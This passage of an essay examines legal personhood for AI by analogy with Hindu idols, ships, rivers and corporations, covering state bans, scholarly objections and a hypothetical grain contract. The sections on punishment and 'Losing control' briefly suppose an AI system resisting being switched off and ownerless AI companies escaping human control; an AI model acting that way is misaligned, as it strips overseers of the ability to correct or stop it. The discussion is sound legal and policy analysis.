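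Splitting the bundle makes the fifth premise easier to defend. An advocate then has to show only that a particular right or responsibility would be worthwhile for a particular kind of AI system, not that personhood as a whole would be worthwhile for AI in general. The Ayodhya judges treated idols and ships in roughly this way. Leibo and colleagues go further than any of the judges and hold that communities confer all personhood, including that of human beings. The argument from idols does not depend on this view, since one can think that an idol is a person only because courts say so, but that a child is a person regardless of what courts or communities decide.

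### The freedom to refuse

If a legislature can make anything a legal person, it can also refuse to, and several American states have refused in advance to make AI one. North Dakota's HB 1361, enacted in 2023, provides that the word "person" in the state's code "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". According to Leshem's *Law's Shifting Circles* (2026), the state's Senate passed the bill 47 to 0 and its House 85 to 5. The bill's sponsor, Cole Christensen, told a committee that he did not believe human rights were "equal to or inferior to spiders, rocks, or artificial intelligence".

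Supporters of the bill noticed that rivers were becoming legal persons and warned that robots and computers might be next. They saw the same resemblance that advocates of AI personhood see, but responded by excluding rivers, robots and computers alike. Read literally, the wording would also exclude Hindu idols.

Idaho had passed the first such law in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Utah's law forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water and various other things. Tennessee has a law that deals only with AI. At least four states had such laws by May 2026, and Leshem also lists bills in Alaska, California, Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Washington. Ohio's bill would also bar anyone from considering an AI system conscious, although whether a system is conscious is a question of fact that legislation can't settle.

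Leshem mainly objects that these measures treat personhood as all or nothing. A state that wanted to let creditors sue an ownerless AI agent, as they can sue a ship, might first have to amend its ban.

The sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws defended them by saying that only human beings are persons, yet both laws leave corporate personhood intact. Idaho's protects any corporation or other legal entity that the state already recognised before 1 July 2022. The sponsor of Utah's law told his colleagues, "A person is a person, and a tree is not." Kalantry, who interviewed him, points out that this cannot explain why a company is a person. Kalantry also opposes personhood for AI, but without claiming that only humans can be persons. Kalantry's objection is that it would let developers avoid responsibility for the harm their products do.

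## Why critics reject the comparison, and the replies

Kalantry worries that developers would use AI personhood to avoid responsibility, which bears on whether the law *should* make AI systems persons. Other critics reject the comparison itself, because they think an idol differs too much from an AI system to serve as a precedent, or that it was never really a person.

### Borrowing awareness from a manager

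Solaiman (2016), in *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees*, accepts that a Hindu idol is a legal person, quoting Lord Shaw on the point, but denies that this supports legal personhood for robots. Solaiman argues that a legal person must be able to exercise rights and perform duties, and that exercising a right takes awareness and choice. An idol has neither, and nor does a company apart from its people, but both qualify because human beings supply these capacities for them. When a company is on trial for a crime, common-law courts treat the intentions of its senior executives as the company's own. Similarly, the shebait's decisions count as the idol's. Solaiman argues that a robot has no human whose decisions count as its own in this way.

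Solaiman thinks robots are more like chimpanzees than idols. In 2015 a New York judge, Barbara Jaffe, refused to treat two laboratory chimpanzees as persons who could challenge their detention. She had evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors and show empathy, but she followed an earlier ruling that animals cannot have a person's rights because they cannot bear legal duties. Solaiman reasons that autonomy will not make robots legal persons, since these abilities were not enough for the chimpanzees.

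But if a court appointed a human manager to hold an AI system's money, read the court papers and decide whether to sue, the AI could apparently rely on her awareness and choice, as the Thakur relied on its shebait's. Solaiman does not consider this case. The paper admits that idols and robots are both artefacts that people can destroy, but distinguishes the idol "clearly because of its being a juristic person", which is the status in dispute. Solaiman also describes idols and companies as made up of human beings "one way or another". That is true of a company, but the Thakur had no members.

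Some writers have proposed that owners and others should pay for a robot's insurance, and Solaiman asks why they should if the robot is a separate person. But Jadulal and Ranganmoni paid for the Thakur's house and fund, and nobody thought this made the Thakur any less separate from them.

Solaiman also says that an idol's rights and duties are those of its managers, which goes further than the Privy Council did. If the Thakur's rights had been Pramatha's, the Privy Council would have had no reason to ask for a disinterested next friend.

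A better version of the objection is that an AI system can act without its manager's knowledge. A shebait decides everything that an idol does in law, whereas an AI system might sign five hundred contracts overnight while its manager is asleep. Solaiman was writing about industrial robots with limited self-control, and concluded only that robots did not qualify "at this stage". Greater autonomy makes an AI system less dependent on a manager, but it also weakens the comparison with an idol.

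Other critics object that a court could not imprison an AI system that broke the law, and that its victims would have nothing left to claim once its account was empty. Creditors faced a similar problem with the International Tin Council, an organisation run by people, which several governments had set up as a legal person. It borrowed heavily while trying to control the tin market and became insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors sued the governments, but the House of Lords found no rule that made them pay. The creditors of an AI system might fare worse, since there might be nobody behind it to sue.

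Solaiman would avoid the problem by continuing to treat robots as products. The suppliers or users at fault would pay for the harm, and compulsory insurance would cover accidents that were nobody's fault.

### Whether the idol is really the person

Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, doubts that courts can turn an idol into a person by declaring it one. Kurki's *Can Nature Hold Rights?* (2022) distinguishes three things that people often conflate under the term "legal person": the legal platform, which is a named bundle of rights and duties; the passive party, who holds the rights; and the active party, who administers them. When a baby inherits money, the rights to it belong to the baby's platform, the baby is the passive party, and a parent is usually the active party.

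The Thakur had a platform, consisting of rights to a house and a fund, and the shebait administered it. But Kurki cannot find a passive party. On Kurki's view, only something that can be wronged can hold a claim-right, and only sentient beings can be wronged, because only they have experiences and a stake in how things go for them. Kurki calls such beings ultimately valuable, meaning that their value does not derive from their value to anyone else. A river or a work of art may matter enormously, but on this view its value derives from its value to someone else.

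Kurki does not deny that the law on idols and rivers is valid. In an English case about a man wrongfully imprisoned on Minorca, the court treated the island as part of London so that he could get justice. The ruling had real effects, but Minorca was still not part of London. Likewise, a legislature may have good reasons to treat a river as a person, although Kurki thinks the arrangement is really a trust or foundation. Kurki's argument directly challenges Salmond's view that the law could personify an imaginary being. Kurki imagines corrupt rulers who register the Great Spaghetti Monster as a legal person, give it tax breaks and appoint themselves its spokesmen. Judges might have to apply the rules, but nobody else would need to conclude that the monster had rights.

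Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, assigns the idol's legal platform, and with it the idol's rights, to the idol's administrator. This fits the Mullick case badly, since the doctrine of idol personhood exists largely to stop administrators (shebaits) from treating the god's property as their own. Kurki's analysis of the Whanganui River, in which the guardians owe their duties to all the sentient beings that depend on the river, would suit idols better, because Indian courts already regard worshippers as the beneficiaries of an idol's endowment.

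If Kurki is right, the argument for AI loses two of its three examples, leaving only corporations, which Kurki thinks can hold rights because groups of people can have shared interests and act together. But Kurki's objection would not prevent a legislature from setting up a fund connected with an AI system and appointing someone to run it, whatever philosophers called the arrangement.

Kurki also thinks that an AI system with no feelings could be an active legal person, which no idol could be. The system could make a contract as long as its business partners could rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing, even if it did not understand promises as a human does.

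Kurki treats punishment similarly. An AI system that trades shares might calculate that illegally obtaining inside information would be profitable even after allowing for the risk of a fine. A larger fine would change the calculation, even if the system could not feel fear. The threat of disabling it could also work, because a disabled system cannot pursue its goals. This partly answers the worry about sanctions, provided the system makes such calculations correctly. However, a system with a reason to avoid being disabled may also resist people who want to switch it off for safety.

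Kurki does not think every AI system that trades is a legal person. A bank's trading software uses the bank's money in the bank's name, so it is a tool. If the bank put the software in charge of a subsidiary, the arrangement would resemble the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master allowed a slave to manage and could take back at any time. Managing the fund did not make the slave a legal person, and running the subsidiary would not make the software one. To become one, the software would need a platform that nobody could take away.

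The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already permit this. Someone founds a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will act as a piece of software determines, and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. Kurki accepts that if the method works, the software would be a legal person and could even hold claim-rights without having any interests. Kurki's example is a foundation for preserving an old manuscript, run entirely by an AI system. The system would hold rights as the foundation's administrator and lose them when a newer system replaced it.

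Oza (2026), in *Personification in Private Law*, argues against Kurki that a non-sentient thing such as a river or an idol can be a legal person. Oza's argument relies on the fact that private law allows one party to have a power, for instance to sell land or bring a lawsuit, while another exercises it. According to Oza, personifying something in this way creates a new locus of decision-making authority. Shaw's proviso about proper worship illustrates this, because it separated the Thakur's decisions from the shebait's own.

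Kurki could reply that a trustee's decisions work in much the same way and that nobody thinks a trust fund is a person. The disagreement is about whether a legal person has to be someone who can be wronged, or only something to which the law attributes decisions. The second view seems closer to what the Indian courts have been doing, and it would not disqualify an AI system for lacking feeling either. Oza treats whether such personification is justified as a separate question from whether it is possible.

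### When the ward can act

A Hindu idol can sign a contract only through its shebait, the person who manages its affairs, whereas an AI system can act on its own. For many critics, this difference matters more than whether the AI has feelings.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) point out in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when an object causes harm, the law normally holds a person responsible, such as the manufacturer of a faulty car or the owner of a dog. This works best when people control the object and can predict what it will do. They argue that some future AI systems will fit the category of object badly, and that courts that insist on it will reach inconsistent results. For example, someone may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, but the law does not allow people to marry an object or leave it property.

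The river model does not remove this difficulty. Alexander and colleagues argue that a river remains an object even after the law has supposedly made it a person, and that the legal person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. They likewise read the ship cases as lawsuits about property that give the ship itself no legal standing. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Ayodhya judges' view of ships as persons for a limited purpose, and it weakens the comparison that Leibo and colleagues draw between ships and ownerless AI agents.

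If a legislature copied the river model for AI, it would create a board of human guardians, and the AI system would still be an object. The legislature would also have to find the guardians, because an AI system has no traditional custodians like the Whanganui River's Māori tribes or the Thakur's Mullick family. The company that built the system would be the obvious choice, since it understands the system best, but it also profits from the system and may be to blame when something goes wrong.

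This objection is not fatal, because a guardian does not have to be traditional. The Privy Council wanted an outsider even for the Thakur. But it is harder to say what an outsider should try to achieve for an AI system if nobody has defined the system's purpose.

### Cheap persons and thin funds

A founder who endows an idol gives up property to maintain it, but a company might create AI persons to keep its property away from people with claims against it. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies this danger in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability, under which the owners can lose what they put into the entity but do not have to pay its remaining debts.

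AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. If a firm runs a hundred AI entities with $10,000 each and one causes $500,000 of harm, the victim can collect only $10,000, although the entities hold $1 million between them. Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital does not help much, because the owner can choose how much business to put into each one.

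Many of the entities may also run on the same underlying model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Insurance would be least reliable here because it works by pooling risks that mostly do not materialise together. The developer is best placed to prevent the defect but, under current liability rules, bears only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca calculates that the developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that the entities' operators could not pay. Even a rule requiring enough capital to make insolvency very unlikely, like the 99.5% standard in insurance regulation, could give developers almost no reason to prevent rare failures that affect every entity at once.

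Zucca does not conclude that AI personhood is unworkable, and proposes combining the liabilities of entities under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring them to hold capital to pay for the harm. These remedies address limited liability, which a legislature could withhold even if it allowed an AI system to own property and make contracts.

### Losing control

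In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, argue that personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". Natural personhood would require the right sort of consciousness, and they think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious. Juristic personhood does not depend on consciousness, so the example of idols supports only juristic personhood for AI. Against this, they warn of "machine corporations" and of humans losing control of AI.

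Bayern's company without members shows how this might happen. Its software could own property and make contracts indefinitely, with no shareholder to dismiss it. An idol poses no such risk because it can do nothing without its shebait. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons stay in control and that the law require registration and readable decisions. A human guardian with real authority would partly meet these recommendations, but the more decisions the guardian had to approve, the less reason there would be to make the AI system a legal person rather than a tool.

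Hoel's *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), a summary for general readers, predicts that individuals, companies and AI systems themselves will soon press for AI personhood. The title of the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode with Aguirre, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, states the claim about control more bluntly.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply to the worry that rights would make it unlawful to switch off a dangerous AI system. They argue that American law would allow officials to suspend such a system, subject to regular safety reviews, even if it were a natural person with something like a right to continued existence. The suspension would have to be reversible, with the system's state saved, and permanent deletion would be harder to justify. A juristic person with narrower rights should be even easier to suspend,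 and a legislature could make the off-switch a condition of its legal status.

The legal argument is persuasive, but a legal power to suspend an AI system is useful only if officials can find the system and it cannot stop them. That power also does not prevent the system from building up wealth and influence while it is behaving well.

### A hypothetical: the wheat contract

Suppose a legislature makes an AI system a juristic person so that it can trade grain for profit. The developer gives it a fund of $200,000, and the law makes the developer its guardian, with a shebait's powers and duties. Because of a fault in the developer's software, the AI agrees to sell wheat to a bakery far below the market price. It cannot deliver, and the bakery has to spend an extra $500,000 to buy wheat elsewhere.

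A court would first have to decide whether the contract binds the AI. If the developer had signed it as guardian, the court could start from the idol cases and ask whether the developer was managing the fund for the AI's benefit. But the AI made this contract itself. The court could hold the AI to it as it would an adult, or let the guardian cancel it as if a child had made it, which would leave the bakery with the loss. Kurki's scheme allows either. The idol doctrine does not help the court choose, because idols do not make contracts on their own.

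If the contract is binding and the bakery sues, the developer would normally speak for the AI, as a shebait speaks for an idol. But the AI may have a claim against the developer over the faulty software, and the developer is unlikely to sue itself. The court could follow the Mullick order and appoint a disinterested next friend to bring the claim. The next friend could work out the AI's interests from the purpose of the fund, much as courts look to the founder's purpose in idol cases. If the AI objected to the next friend's strategy, however, the idol cases would not help, because an idol cannot contradict the person who speaks for it.

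Somebody also has to notice the conflict of interest. The Mullicks watched one another, and worshippers may complain if a shebait neglects a temple. The bakery now has a reason to watch the developer, because it wants the fund to be as large as possible. Before the contract failed, the developer could have drained the fund by charging the AI excessive fees, and perhaps nobody would have known or cared. Under the idol doctrine a court can intervene, but someone has to bring the case, so the legislature would need to make an auditor or regulator responsible for watching the developer and going to court.

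The AI's fund would pay first, just as an idol's endowment pays its taxes. Kurki points out in *Legal Personhood* that an AI system can pay compensation only if it can own property. After the fund pays its $200,000, the bakery is still $300,000 short. Shaw's judgment was about where a god should live and does not establish who covers such a debt. If the next friend wins the claim against the developer, the money goes into the fund and the bakery can collect the rest. If the claim fails, or nobody brings it, the bakery bears the remaining loss and the developer loses only what it put in. Under Zucca's proposals, the developer would be liable for the defect in its model and would have to hold enough capital to pay, so the bakery would not depend on the next friend.
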